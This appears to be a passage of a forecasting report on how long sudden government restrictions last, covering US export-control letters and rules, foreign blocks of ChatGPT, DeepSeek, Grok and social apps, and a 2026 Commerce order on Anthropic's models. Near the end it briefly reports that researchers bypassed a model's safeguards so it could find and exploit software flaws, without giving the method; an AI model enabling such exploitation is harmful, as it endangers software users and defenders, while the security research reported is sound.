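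A change of administration also complicates the cases from 2020 and 2021. No higher court suspended the injunctions for WeChat, TikTok, Xiaomi or Luokung, and all four restrictions had ended by mid-June 2021. But the administration that imposed them had left office in January, and its successor had little reason to keep defending them. WuXi's early win is the only one in the table where the administration that imposed the restriction still had more than two years left in office.

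## Export restrictions on chips and software that were withdrawn or kept

Export controls rarely reach a court. Since 2022 the US Commerce Department has abruptly restricted exports of AI chips, chipmaking tools, chip-design software, jet engines and ethane (a gas used to make plastics), and no judge blocked any of these measures. Where a restriction ended, the government withdrew it, usually as part of a deal with China.

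The table lists the best-known is-informed letters from before June 2026 and some similar export measures. "Relief" means the government withdrew or suspended the restriction, or promised to license the sales.

| Restriction | Start | What happened | Days to relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking tools for advanced Chinese plants | 2022 | Became a rule in October 2022 | None |
| Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips, and similar AMD chips | 26 August 2022 | Became a rule in October 2022 | None |
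| TSMC: advanced chips for Chinese customers | 11 November 2024 | Became a rule in January 2025 | None |
| AI Diffusion Rule | 15 January 2025 | Dropped in May 2025; formally rescinded 19 November 2026 | Never enforced |
| Nvidia's H20 chip | 9 April 2025 | Government promised licences in July 2025 | 96 |
| Chip-design software | 23–29 May 2025 | Withdrawn 2 July 2025 | 34–40 |
| Ethane | Late May 2025 | Withdrawn 2 July 2025 | About 40 |
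| Jet engines for the Chinese planemaker COMAC | Late May 2025 | Lifted early July 2025 | About 35 |
| Affiliates rule | 29 September 2025 | Suspended 10 November 2025 | 42 |
| Chipmaking tools for Hua Hong | April 2026 | No known end | None known |
| Remote access to AI chips, and sales to five countries | 19 November 2026 | In force | Too early |

Two entries fit the definition of a sudden restriction poorly. The AI Diffusion Rule gave companies about four months to comply. In the jet engine case, Commerce suspended licences it had already granted, though the manufacturer still had to stop shipping.

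The rows for the 2022 letters count as one episode because the letters were parts of one policy, and so do the rows for the three restrictions of May 2025. Excluding the Diffusion Rule and the November 2026 rule, there are six episodes. Relief came within 60 days in two of them (33%) and within 100 days in three (50%). These counts also exclude the June 2026 letter to Anthropic, which Commerce lifted after 18 days, according to the dates in Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes that letter as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

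### Letters that became rules

On 26 August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to export its A100 and forthcoming H100 chips to China or Russia. Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements* quotes the company's regulatory filing. According to Fortune (2022), AMD also reported new restrictions, and Nvidia said up to $400 million of its sales were at risk.

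BIS announced its rule on chip exports to China 42 days later. It had also sent letters that year to the chipmaking-tool companies Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA. The restrictions in both sets of letters became rules that covered more companies, according to The Standard's *US orders chip equipment companies to halt some shipments*. The letters probably prevented a rush of shipments while BIS finished writing the rule.

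Nvidia got no relief from the change. Global Trade Alert's *Government restricts the export of NVIDIA chips to China and Russia*, an entry in a database of trade measures, lists no revocation date, and the licence requirement has lasted more than four years. Nvidia softened the effect by designing weaker chips for the Chinese market, including the H20, that stayed within the limits.

The letter to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, followed the same course. In November 2024 Commerce ordered TSMC to stop supplying Chinese customers with certain advanced chips used for AI, after a TSMC-made chip turned up in a processor sold by the blacklisted Chinese company Huawei. BIS published a broader rule 66 days after the order took effect, which presumes that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. In November 2026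 BIS made that presumption harder to overcome for some chip designers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The law firm sees a clear long-term trend towards tighter chip controls since October 2022, "albeit in fits and starts".

### Measures the government traded away

On 23 May 2025 BIS told Cadence, one of three companies that dominate chip-design software, that it needed a licence for sales involving anyone in China. The requirement also covered Chinese military users elsewhere, according to the company's filing as quoted by TipRanks. The other two companies, Synopsys and Siemens, also received letters. Synopsys received its letter on 29 May.

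The restriction was a response to China's slow approval of rare earth exports, according to Trivium China's *US lifts ban on EDA software sales to China* (2025). China dominates production of these metals, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. The US government thought the delays violated the spirit of a trade truce the two countries had reached in Geneva that month. Talks in London in June were supposed to settle the matter, but the software ban lasted a few more weeks.

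Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported that BIS withdrew the software letters on 2 July, along with one to Enterprise Products Partners, a pipeline company that exports ethane. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Design Software Makers Win US Reprieve in China Trade Deal* (2025) describes the withdrawal as part of carrying out a trade deal. Synopsys (2025) announced the same day that it was working to restore access for Chinese customers, so the restrictions affected customers for slightly longer than they were legally in force.

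BIS only partly eased the ethane restriction at first. In late June, it let companies load ethane onto tankers and sail to China but not unload it there without permission. Reporters could fairly say that the government had eased the restriction, even though Chinese buyers still had no ethane.

The H20 case took longer and ended less definitely. The government told Nvidia on 9 April 2025 that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China, and on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia expected a $5.5 billion charge, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. Three months later the government assured the company that it could resume shipments. Becher calls this a quiet reversal in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

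The US government promised to grant licences for the H20 but kept the licence requirement, so the restriction was eased rather than lifted. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Meanwhile, Chinese regulators were discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip.

A licence may not lead to a delivery. EconoTimes (2026) reports, from records released by a House committee, that BIS approved sales of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026. The entries are marked "Approved, not shipped". A forecasting question about these chips therefore needs to specify whether it concerns the licence requirement, the licences or the deliveries, since the answers could differ.

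### The affiliates rule and its suspension

In September 2025 BIS issued its affiliates rule, which extended the restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm in which they held a stake of 50 percent or more. Ten days later China announced broad new controls on rare earths. After President Trump met President Xi Jinping at the end of October, each government suspended its new measures for a year. The affiliates rule had been in effect for 42 days.

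The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026. On 5 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed a notice, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), extending it to 10 January 2027. The extension was for only two months, compared with a year the first time, though DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) presents it as good news for the truce.

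BIS has not abandoned the rule, and in the notice it commits to considering public comments on the rule in future rulemaking. By early December 2026, the suspension had lasted about nine times as long as the rule had been in force, and exporters still had to plan for the rule's return. BIS seems more likely to extend the suspension again in January than to let the rule return, given how both governments have behaved since the truce began. The short extension is some evidence for a return, since it keeps that threat close during negotiations.

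### How a new administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule five days before President Biden left office. It would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and controlled the export of some AI model weights. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025, two days before companies were due to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

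The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule 18 months later, on 19 November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule had formally lasted 673 days, though BIS never enforced it. However, its effective duration was slightly more than zero. Morrison Foerster notes that companies were unsure which parts were still valid, particularly those that repeated earlier BIS guidance.

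The rescission was also incomplete. BIS removed the control on model weights but kept applying its controls worldwide to foreign-made chips that depend on US technology. It kept one of the rule's licence exceptions, which covers chip manufacturing.

The same document imposed new restrictions. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the chips are for a company with US headquarters or a US parent. They also need one if they know the chips are going to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Data centres that were already doing this have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". A forecast that the Diffusion Rule would be rescinded has come true, but a company selling chips to Malaysia may be no less restricted than before.

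### What a forecaster could have known on the first day

The government's stated reason for a restriction would not have helped predict how long it would last. BIS justified the Cadence letter, which it later withdrew, by the risk of military use in China (Kirkland & Ellis, 2025). It gave the same reason in its August 2022 letter to Nvidia (Lowenstein Sandler, 2022), and that restriction is now in its fifth year. Knowing that the government intended a restriction to last would not have helped either. Officials told Nvidia that the H20 requirement was indefinite, but they relented three months later.

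The president at the time is a better predictor of the outcome. Both episodes from the Biden years ended in permanent rules, and all three from 2025 ended in relief. BIS rarely used "is informed" letters in 2022, according to Lowenstein Sandler. The Trump administration has used them fairly often but has not always turned them into regulations, The Standard reported.

The United States may have lifted the 2025 measures because they coincided with an unsettled dispute over tariffs and rare earths. A government can trade away a restriction only if the other side has something it wants, and in 2025 China was withholding rare earths that American manufacturers needed. Neither the 2022 letters nor the TSMC letter arose from a dispute like that. They closed a specific gap in the controls on advanced chips, and withdrawing them would have reopened it.

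The Hua Hong letters are harder to explain this way. In April 2026 Commerce ordered several toolmakers to stop some shipments to two plants owned by Hua Hong, China's second-largest chipmaker. US officials believed the plants might make China's most advanced chips. Trump was due to meet Xi in Beijing the following month, so withdrawing the letters seemed like a concession he could offer. No withdrawal has become public since. Perhaps the truce then in place had reduced the pressure to make concessions, or perhaps the administration cared more about chipmaking tools than about the items it made concessions on in 2025.

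The government has traded away restrictions that protect a technological lead as well as restrictions on ordinary goods. The restriction on ethane was hard to defend on security grounds and hurt American producers. But the government also traded away the restriction on American chip design software, which China's chip designers rely on heavily. There was a serious security case against selling the H20 too. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, argued in April 2025 that Chinese companies were probably already using the chip in supercomputers that violated existing controls.

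Six episodes are too few to choose between these explanations. A feature that is unrelated to the outcome and applies to three of the six episodes has a one in ten chance of perfectly separating the three kept restrictions from the three reversed ones. Someone who tests seven such features has about a 50% chance of finding at least one that does.

The November 2026 rule will be another test of whether such controls last. *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that BIS issued it in the same week that Trump planned to visit China, amid divisions within the administration, and that officials were preparing for a possible Chinese response. Given that timing, the rule could be traded away in talks with China. But it also closes a gap in controls that have been growing since 2022, as the TSMC letter did, which is a reason to keep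 it. Being a full regulation gives it little protection, because the affiliates rule was one too.

If a restriction on exports to China arises from an active trade dispute, a reasonable starting estimate for the chance of relief within 100 days is perhaps 65%. If it closes a gap in existing chip controls and no such dispute is under way, the estimate is perhaps 20%. These figures are a poor guide to an order against a single American AI company, because there may be no foreign government to bargain with. The company would have to offer something itself in exchange for relief, such as stronger safeguards.

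### Why courts play almost no part

Section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act exempts export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its requirements for public comment and its provisions on court review. Challengers can mostly bring only constitutional claims or argue that the agency exceeded its legal powers, which is much harder to win than an ordinary challenge. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit rejected a case brought by Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that Commerce had blacklisted over alleged forced labour. The court held that the company could not use the Administrative Procedure Act and had to show that Commerce had violated a clear and mandatory limit in the statute. Xiaomi and WuXi won their cases against the Pentagon by showing that its evidence was weak, but that would not be enough to win against Commerce.

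The timing of relief also discourages lawsuits. In two of the three episodes where relief came, it took no more than 42 days, less time than many courts would have needed to rule on a preliminary injunction. Nvidia, with billions of dollars at stake over the H20, lobbied the president instead of suing.

Companies also have to keep dealing with BIS. In February 2026, Applied Materials agreed to pay the agency $253 million to settle an inquiry into shipments to China. BIS suspended an order that would bar the company from exporting some of its products, but can reinstate it if the company breaks the settlement terms. Two months later, the company reportedly received one of the Hua Hong letters. Suing BIS would not in itself break the settlement, but few companies in that position would want to antagonise the agency.

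The earlier worked example assumed a 40% chance that a challenger would win an injunction, which gave a 14% chance that a court would be blocking the restriction after 60 days. For these reasons, a 10% chance of an injunction seems more realistic for an is-informed letter, which lowers the 14% to about 4%.

The exemption makes controls easier both to impose and to lift. BIS suspended the affiliates rule without first inviting comments, and extended the suspension without considering the comments it had received on the rule. Relief can follow within days once the president agrees to a deal.

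### Letters that never become public

BIS does not publish is-informed letters. The public usually learns of one when a listed company expects losses large enough that it has to tell investors, as Nvidia did in 2022 and Cadence and Synopsys did in 2025. Letters to privately owned companies, or letters that affect only a small share of sales, can stay secret indefinitely.

Sometimes a letter becomes known only through a leak. The report of the Hua Hong letters relied on unnamed sources, and Commerce declined to comment. Applied Materials' quarterly report for the period ending 26 July 2026 includes a long discussion of trade risks, but that discussion describes export limits only in general terms and does not mention a letter about Hua Hong. If BIS withdrew that letter, no one outside the company might find out.

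Secrecy probably makes relief look more common and faster than it is. A restriction that costs a company billions of dollars is more likely to become public, and also more likely to attract lobbying and to be useful as a concession in negotiations. A minor letter that stays in force for years produces no news, whereas companies have a reason to announce a withdrawal. Shares in Synopsys and Cadence, for example, rose by as much as 6% after BIS withdrew its letters.

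Some bias runs in the other direction, because BIS could also withdraw a letter before anyone outside the company hears of it, but the first effect is probably larger. If there were nine hidden episodes besides the six known ones, and relief came within 100 days in two of them, the true rate would be five in 15, or 33%, instead of 50%.

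## Blocks on apps and chatbots outside the United States

Foreign blocks provide start and end dates that US export controls often lack, because millions of people notice when a government blocks an app, while an is-informed letter can stay secret. Six of the foreign blocks restricted AI chatbots.

The table covers 14 blocks that a government or regulator imposed without a court order. "Days" means the time until access returned.

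| Block | Imposed by | Complaint | Dates | Days | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy | Data protection authority | Privacy, no age checks | 31 March to 28 April 2023 | 28 | Company met conditions |
| DeepSeek, Italy | Data protection authority | Privacy | From 30 January 2025 | No known end | Company rejected EU law |
| DeepSeek, South Korea | Privacy commission (recommendation) | Privacy | 15 February to 28 April 2025 | 72 | Company partly complied |
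| Grok, Indonesia | Communications ministry | Sexualised deepfakes | 10 January to 1 February 2026 | 22 | Written commitment |
| Grok, Malaysia | Communications regulator | Sexualised deepfakes | 11 to 23 January 2026 | 12 | New safeguards |
| Grok, Philippines | Cybercrime and telecoms agencies | Sexualised deepfakes | 16 to 21 January 2026 | 5 | Company's promises |
| TikTok and 58 other apps, India | IT ministry | National security | From 29 June 2020 | No known end | Made permanent in 2021 |
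| TikTok, Pakistan | Telecoms regulator | Indecent content | 9 to 19 October 2020 | 10 | Promise to moderate |
| Twitter, Nigeria | Federal government | Political dispute, then registration and tax | June 2021 to January 2022 | 223 | Company accepted terms |
| TikTok, Pakistan | Telecoms regulator | Indecent content | July to November 2021 | About 120 | Promise to moderate |
| Telegram, Iraq | Telecoms ministry | Leaks of personal data | August 2023 | Just over 7 | Government restored access |
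| TikTok, Nepal | Cabinet | Social harmony | 13 November 2023 to 22 August 2024 | 283 | Company accepted terms |
| X, Pakistan | Interior ministry | National security | 17 February 2024 to 7 May 2025 | 445 | Restored during a conflict with India |
| 26 platforms, Nepal | Government | Failure to register | 4 to 8 September 2025 | 4 | Government gave way to protests |

### Chatbots

On 20 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, received a report of a breach affecting ChatGPT users' conversations and subscribers' payment details. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* reports that eleven days later the Garante announced an immediate temporary limit on OpenAI's use of Italians' data. In response, OpenAI blocked Italian users and promised to cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

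OpenAI and the Garante, the Italian regulator, met on 5 April. Over the next two days OpenAI wrote to the regulator, offering to cooperate and asking it to revoke the order, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023*. On 12 April the regulator published its conditions and a 30 April deadline. The Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023) states that OpenAI had to explain its data processing, give users and non-users more control over their data, and establish a legal basis for training on that data.

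OpenAI let European users stop it from training on their conversations, and asked Italian users to confirm that they were over 13 and, if they were minors, had a parent's consent. OpenAI could not correct false information about people, so they had to request its deletion instead (Lewis Silkin (2023)). The regulator accepted these measures, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April, two days before the deadline (The Hill's *OpenAI* (2023)). The investigation continued, so an open investigation is weak evidence that a block will last.

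A forecaster would have learned most from the announcement on 12 April. By then OpenAI was cooperating, the regulator had set out its requirements, and both were working towards a date less than three weeks away.

In January 2025 the same regulator asked the Chinese chatbot company DeepSeek what personal data it collected, where it stored the data and how it trained its model. DeepSeek denied operating in Italy, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italy*, and claimed that European law did not apply to it. The Garante (2025) called the response "entirely unsatisfactory" and restricted the company's use of Italians' data the same day. D'Ottavio, in *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation*, describes this order as "definitive", whereas the one against ChatGPT was temporary.

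Sixteen days later, DeepSeek stopped new downloads of its app in South Korea. Its apps disappeared from Apple's and Google's Korean stores that evening (AP, 2025). DeepSeek had accepted a recommendation from the country's privacy commission and was expected to decide for itself when to resume, according to The Asia Business Daily, although Nover described the suspension as a government ban. The commission later found that DeepSeek had transferred users' data and prompts without permission (Reuters, *DeepSeek available to download again in South Korea after suspension*, 2025). DeepSeek rewrote its privacy policy, published it in Korean and accepted some of the commission's recommendations. Downloads resumed on 28 April, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*.

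The legal duration of the Korean block was arguably zero, because there was no binding order. New users could not download the DeepSeek app for 72 days, but Nover noted that DeepSeek's website still worked.

Three countries blocked Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and available through the social network X, within a week in January 2026. Users had been making sexualised fake images of real people, including children. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia did so a day later (Fortune, 2026). Malaysia had already warned X, whose safeguards relied largely on users reporting images after they were made (RSIS, 2026). The Malaysian order cited repeated misuse of Grok (Digital Policy Alert's *Malaysia*). Telecoms officials in the Philippines blocked Grok on 16 January over similar concerns, according to *CICC lifts ban on Grok AI after xAI commits to safety reforms* (Mitra,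 2026).

The Philippines, the last country to block Grok, was the first to restore it. Its cybercrime agency said the developer had promised to remove image manipulation from Grok, according to Interaksyon's *Philippines to restore access to Grok after developer commits to safety fixes* (2026). Newsbytes.PH's *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments* (2026) reported that several agencies had also carried out a technical assessment. Malaysian officials met X on 21 January and lifted their block two days later, after X confirmed that the required safeguards were in place, according to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026).

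Indonesia waited until 1 February to restore access to Grok, and did so conditionally, after X guaranteed in writing that it would obey national law and improve its safeguards (Carmona (2026), in *Indonesia restores conditional access to Grok AI following X Corp commitment*).

The three blocks ended within 11 days of each other, probably because similar changes to Grok satisfied all three governments. Together they therefore provide little more evidence than a single case would. They also suggest that a later block may be very short if the company has already made the necessary changes for another country, so forecasters should check for this.

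Some reported blocks do not affect the public. In October 2026, Sweden's government blocked ChatGPT and Claude only for its own staff, according to Euronews' *Swedish government blocks ChatGPT and Claude. Here’s why* (2026). Such a measure is closer to a US supply-chain designation than to a public ban.

### Social media and messaging apps

India banned TikTok and 58 other apps with Chinese links two weeks after 20 Indian soldiers died in a border clash with China. TikTok said it was complying and offered to meet officials, but the IT ministry made the ban permanent in January 2021. In August 2025, the government said it had not lifted the block after some Indians found that TikTok's website loaded again.

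Nigeria suspended Twitter two days after the company deleted a post by President Muhammadu Buhari. Twitter eventually agreed to open a Nigerian office, pay taxes there and appoint a representative. The Internet Society's *Internet Shutdowns* reports that the suspension lasted 223 days. A West African regional court ruled it unlawful in July 2022, six months after it ended.

Nepal has banned social media platforms twice, and both bans have ended. In 2023 the cabinet banned TikTok, saying it disrupted social harmony. A new government lifted the ban nine months later, after TikTok accepted conditions that included promoting tourism in Nepal. In September 2025 the government banned 26 platforms that had not met new registration requirements. TikTok had registered, so it stayed online.

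The 2025 ban set off mass protests, and security forces reportedly killed more than 75 people, according to *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*, the annual report of the digital rights group Access Now (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026). The government restored the platforms after four days, and the prime minister resigned soon afterwards. UN Geneva (2026), by contrast, describes the ban as coming "amid political unrest", which suggests that the unrest began first.

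Pakistan's telecoms regulator blocked TikTok twice over indecent content, for 10 days in 2020 and for about four months in 2021. Both times it restored the app after TikTok promised stricter moderation. In 2023, social media shutdowns in Pakistan totalled 163 hours, according to the VPN review site Top10VPN. Mobile internet also went down for four days that May, after the arrest of former prime minister Imran Khan.

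Pakistan's block on X began in February 2024, shortly after a disputed election. The interior ministry acknowledged it in court two months later, citing national security. Access returned in May 2025, on the day India launched strikes on Pakistan. The government may have wanted Pakistanis on X to argue the country's case during the conflict.

Iraq's Telegram block was much shorter, lasting a little over a week. Officials said they were worried about personal data. Top10VPN found that demand for VPNs, which disguise a user's location and can get around many blocks, stayed 72% above normal after the block ended.

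### Blocks ordered by courts

Court-ordered blocks belong in a separate reference class because a government cannot simply withdraw them as part of a deal. Brazil's Supreme Court ordered X blocked on 30 August 2024, after the company refused to suspend certain accounts and had no legal representative in the country. X then suspended the accounts, appointed a representative and paid its fines. The court lifted the block on 8 October, after 39 days.

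Courts in Pakistan ordered two blocks of TikTok in 2021, in addition to the regulator's two. The first lasted three weeks and the second a few days. All three court-ordered blocks ended faster than many of the executive ones, but they are too few to show that courts generally restore access faster.

### What the shutdown datasets measure

Several organisations keep much larger records of internet shutdowns. The Internet Society, a nonprofit that promotes open internet access, recorded 916 shutdowns in 61 countries between 2019 and 2025, including both complete blackouts and blocks on particular services (Mitchell, *Tracking Internet Shutdown, 2019—2025*). The Internet Society's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026) found that 70.8% lasted a day or less, so the median was a day or less. Only 4.6%, or about 42 shutdowns, lasted more than 30 days.

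Those figures are a poor guide to how long a chatbot block will last. India accounts for 404 of the shutdowns, nearly all of them regional, and many shutdowns elsewhere are meant to stop exam cheating. Algeria, for example, has cut access to social media for several hours a day during its school-leaving exams, according to TechCabal's *From Egypt to Gabon*.

These shutdowns also follow a timetable. *Destination Unreachable* (Bischof, Pitcher and colleagues, 2023) compared government shutdowns with accidental outages. According to Lantern's summary of the results, 45% of the shutdowns lasted exactly 4.5, 5.5, 8 or 10 hours, and the median gap between shutdowns in the same country was one day. A government that cuts the internet every exam morning for two weeks can therefore add a dozen very short events to a dataset.

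Blocks on particular services sometimes last far longer. The Internet Society reports a median of more than 900 days for those still active, but that figure is biased towards long cases, as is a list of emergencies in force today. It gives no median for the blocks that ended, although it notes that many were short. The longest, China's block on Google, Facebook and other services, had lasted 2,556 days by the end of 2025 when counted from January 2019, but it began before then.

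Other datasets count differently:

| Dataset | Shutdowns | Evidence on duration | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Society, 2019–2025 | 916 | 4.6% lasted more than 30 days | Many brief regional and exam shutdowns |
| Access Now, 2025 | 313 | 75 continued into 2026 | No total length for those still open |
| Top10VPN, 2025 | 212 | Average of about 24 days | Stops counting social media blocks after 365 days |

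The 75 shutdowns that continued into 2026 equal 24% of Access Now's total for 2025. That share is much higher than the Internet Society's 4.6%, partly because Access Now's list for each year includes older blocks that are still running. Platform blocks are also becoming more common. Rosson and Anthonio counted 94 for Access Now in 2025, up from 58 in 2023, and blocks on TikTok rose from six to 16.

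The 24-day average comes from dividing the 120,095 hours in Top10VPN's *The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2025* by its 212 shutdowns. The same calculation for 2019 gives six days. Shutdowns may be getting longer, but Russia's restrictions in 2025 inflated the total, because Top10VPN counts overlapping restrictions separately. Top10VPN also applies a 365-day cut-off, assuming that users have moved to other platforms by then, and this lowers the total.

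The measured end date of a shutdown can depend on the tool used. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (2026) examined scans that count the computers visible on Iran's internet. During one shutdown, the count rose about sevenfold weeks before service returned, although people could not connect any better than before. When service returned, the scans showed a gradual recovery over three weeks, although networks had begun reconnecting at almost the same time as one another.

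The Internet Society's August 2026 report describes one nationwide Iranian shutdown that began on 8 January and was still under way. The Iran study instead identifies more than one shutdown, with service restored after each by the end of June. App blocks pose a further problem because internet providers may carry out the same order differently, as the Internet Society found in Russia. A forecasting question about a block should therefore name the source used to determine when the block has ended.

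### Do fixable complaints lead to short blocks?

Access returned within 30 days in seven of the 14 cases in the first table (50%, with a 95% Wilson confidence interval of 27% to 73%). It returned in no further cases by day 60. The table leaves out the four longest service blocks in the Internet Society's data, in China, Russia, Myanmar and Iran. Adding them lowers the 30-day share to 39%, so 50% may be too high for countries where the government tightly controls the internet.

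The cases suggest that a block ends within weeks if the government wants something specific and the company is willing to provide it, but lasts for years if it stems from hostility towards a foreign state. DeepSeek is the best test of the first part, because the Chinese company faced similar privacy complaints in Italy and South Korea at almost the same time. It cooperated in South Korea and was back in ten weeks, but in Italy it rejected the regulator's authority and the order has no known end.

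Grok and ChatGPT also fit the pattern, but "within weeks" is too optimistic as a general rule. In ten of the 14 cases, the company at least partly met the demands, or the government restored access after a complaint the company could have fixed, as in Iraq. Those ten blocks lasted a median of 25 days, but four lasted more than two months. A complaint that looks fixable may not be the real reason for a block. In Nigeria, the demands for an office and taxes followed a quarrel over the president's post, and in Nepal a new government settled the TikTok dispute.

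The comparison is also somewhat circular, because it is much easier to call a company willing after it has reached a deal than on the first day of a block. Early signs, such as a promise to cooperate or a published list of conditions, are more useful. In OpenAI's case, both appeared within two weeks.

The second part of the pattern also needs revision. India's ban is the clearest example of a block arising from hostility towards another country. Russia's blocks on Facebook and other services, which began just after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, had lasted 1,404 days by the end of 2025. But Myanmar's military blocked social media the day after seizing power, mainly to control its own population, and that block has lasted even longer. Pakistan blocked X for more than a year for domestic reasons, and a conflict with a foreign state seems to have helped end the block.

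Blocks seem to last when the company has nothing to offer that would satisfy the government, perhaps because the government objects to the company's nationality or does not want people to communicate freely on the service. Nepal, however, lifted its ban on 26 platforms after four days, even though most of the companies had not registered, because keeping it had become politically dangerous.

When a government outside the United States blocks a chatbot, a reasonable starting estimate is a 70% chance that access returns within 60 days if the regulator has published specific conditions and the company has promised to meet them. A 10% chance seems more reasonable if the company rejects the regulator's authority or the government objects to the company's nationality. Both estimates rely partly on judgement because the chatbot cases involve only three companies.

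### What does not carry over to the United States

Most foreign governments blocked a service from another country by acting on internet providers, app stores or local users' data. The US order of June 2026 targeted an American developer, Anthropic, which took two of its models down for everyone, as AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reported. Users can often get around a national block with a VPN, but no one can use a model that its developer has switched off until the developer restores access. Foreign blocks may therefore have affected determined users for less time than the table suggests.

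Bargaining with a foreign regulator also differs from bargaining with the US government. OpenAI could have left the Italian market and kept most of its business, and DeepSeek behaved as though it had little to lose there. An American company cannot easily escape its own government, so it has a stronger reason to settle quickly. However, the Garante published the conditions OpenAI had to meet, while a US agency can send an is-informed letter without saying publicly what would lead it to withdraw the letter. Without published conditions, a forecaster loses the most useful early sign from the Italian case.

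No court ruling ended any of the 14 blocks, but US judges stopped the 2020 bans on WeChat and TikTok before they took effect. The foreign record therefore probably understates how often a court would stop a US ban on an app. The record is less misleading for export controls, which US courts rarely block.

India's ban is a better comparison for a US order against a Chinese chatbot than for one against an American model, because a Chinese company cannot change its nationality as easily as an American developer can change its safeguards. Even then the comparison is loose, since the US dispute over TikTok ended with the sale of most of the app's American business, an option India did not offer.

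## The 2026 US restrictions on frontier AI models

In 2026 the US government restricted Anthropic, an American AI developer, in two ways. A Commerce Department letter in June cut off every user's access to two AI models, and Commerce withdrew it after 18 days without a court ruling. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, announced in February and formalised in March, affected government work only. The designation rested on two laws. A judge ruled it unlawful under one of them, but almost three months later, in late November, it was still in force under the other.

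### The letter on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5 days before the letter arrived. According to AP, Anthropic later wrote that the government's concerns came from a report by researchers at Amazon, its main cloud provider. The researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model find and potentially exploit software weaknesses. Officials were already worried because Anthropic had warned earlier in the year that its Mythos model was very good at finding such flaws.

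Commerce sent the letter on 12 June. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States, as Mayer Brown explains. Anthropic replied that it could not block only foreigners at short notice. DiMolfetta (2026) reported the next day, in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*, that the company had disabled both models for all customers.

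Commerce cited two powers. One lets it place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China or Russia. Mayer Brown accepted that the security concern had a factual basis but doubted that these powers covered the letter's restrictions. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 BIS had advised companies that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it. The letter also applied to every foreigner, while the rule on military-intelligence users is limited to particular countries.

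Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, made a version of this argument in court. It asked a judge to block the letter, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its legal powers. The suit was still pending when Mayer Brown described it on 30 June, the day Commerce withdrew the letter. The withdrawal probably left the judge with little to decide, so Commerce could use the same untested legal theory again.

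### How access returned

The government eased restrictions on Mythos 5 first, although it was the more powerful model. On 26 June Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent a second letter that exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic described the partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not cover Fable 5, the model whose safeguards the researchers had bypassed.

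The government had its own reasons to want Mythos back. Court records from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon show that the company briefed senior officials on an earlier Mythos model in the spring and gave government partners access to it. According to news reports at the time, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it. A model that finds software flaws is useful to people who have to fix them, so the shutdown hurt the government as well as Anthropic.

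Commerce withdrew the whole directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. In a letter explaining the decision, Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Lutnick added that Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic announced that Commerce had lifted the controls and that Fable 5 would be available worldwide the next day.

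Anthropic's concessions look modest. The company had already been briefing officials on its models before releasing them, and a company that sells AI for security work would want to detect misuse anyway. The promise about future models was new, and it gave the government a role in releases that the June letter did not mention. Officials were still worried. On the day Commerce lifted the restrictions, the CIA director compared the most advanced AI models to nuclear weapons.

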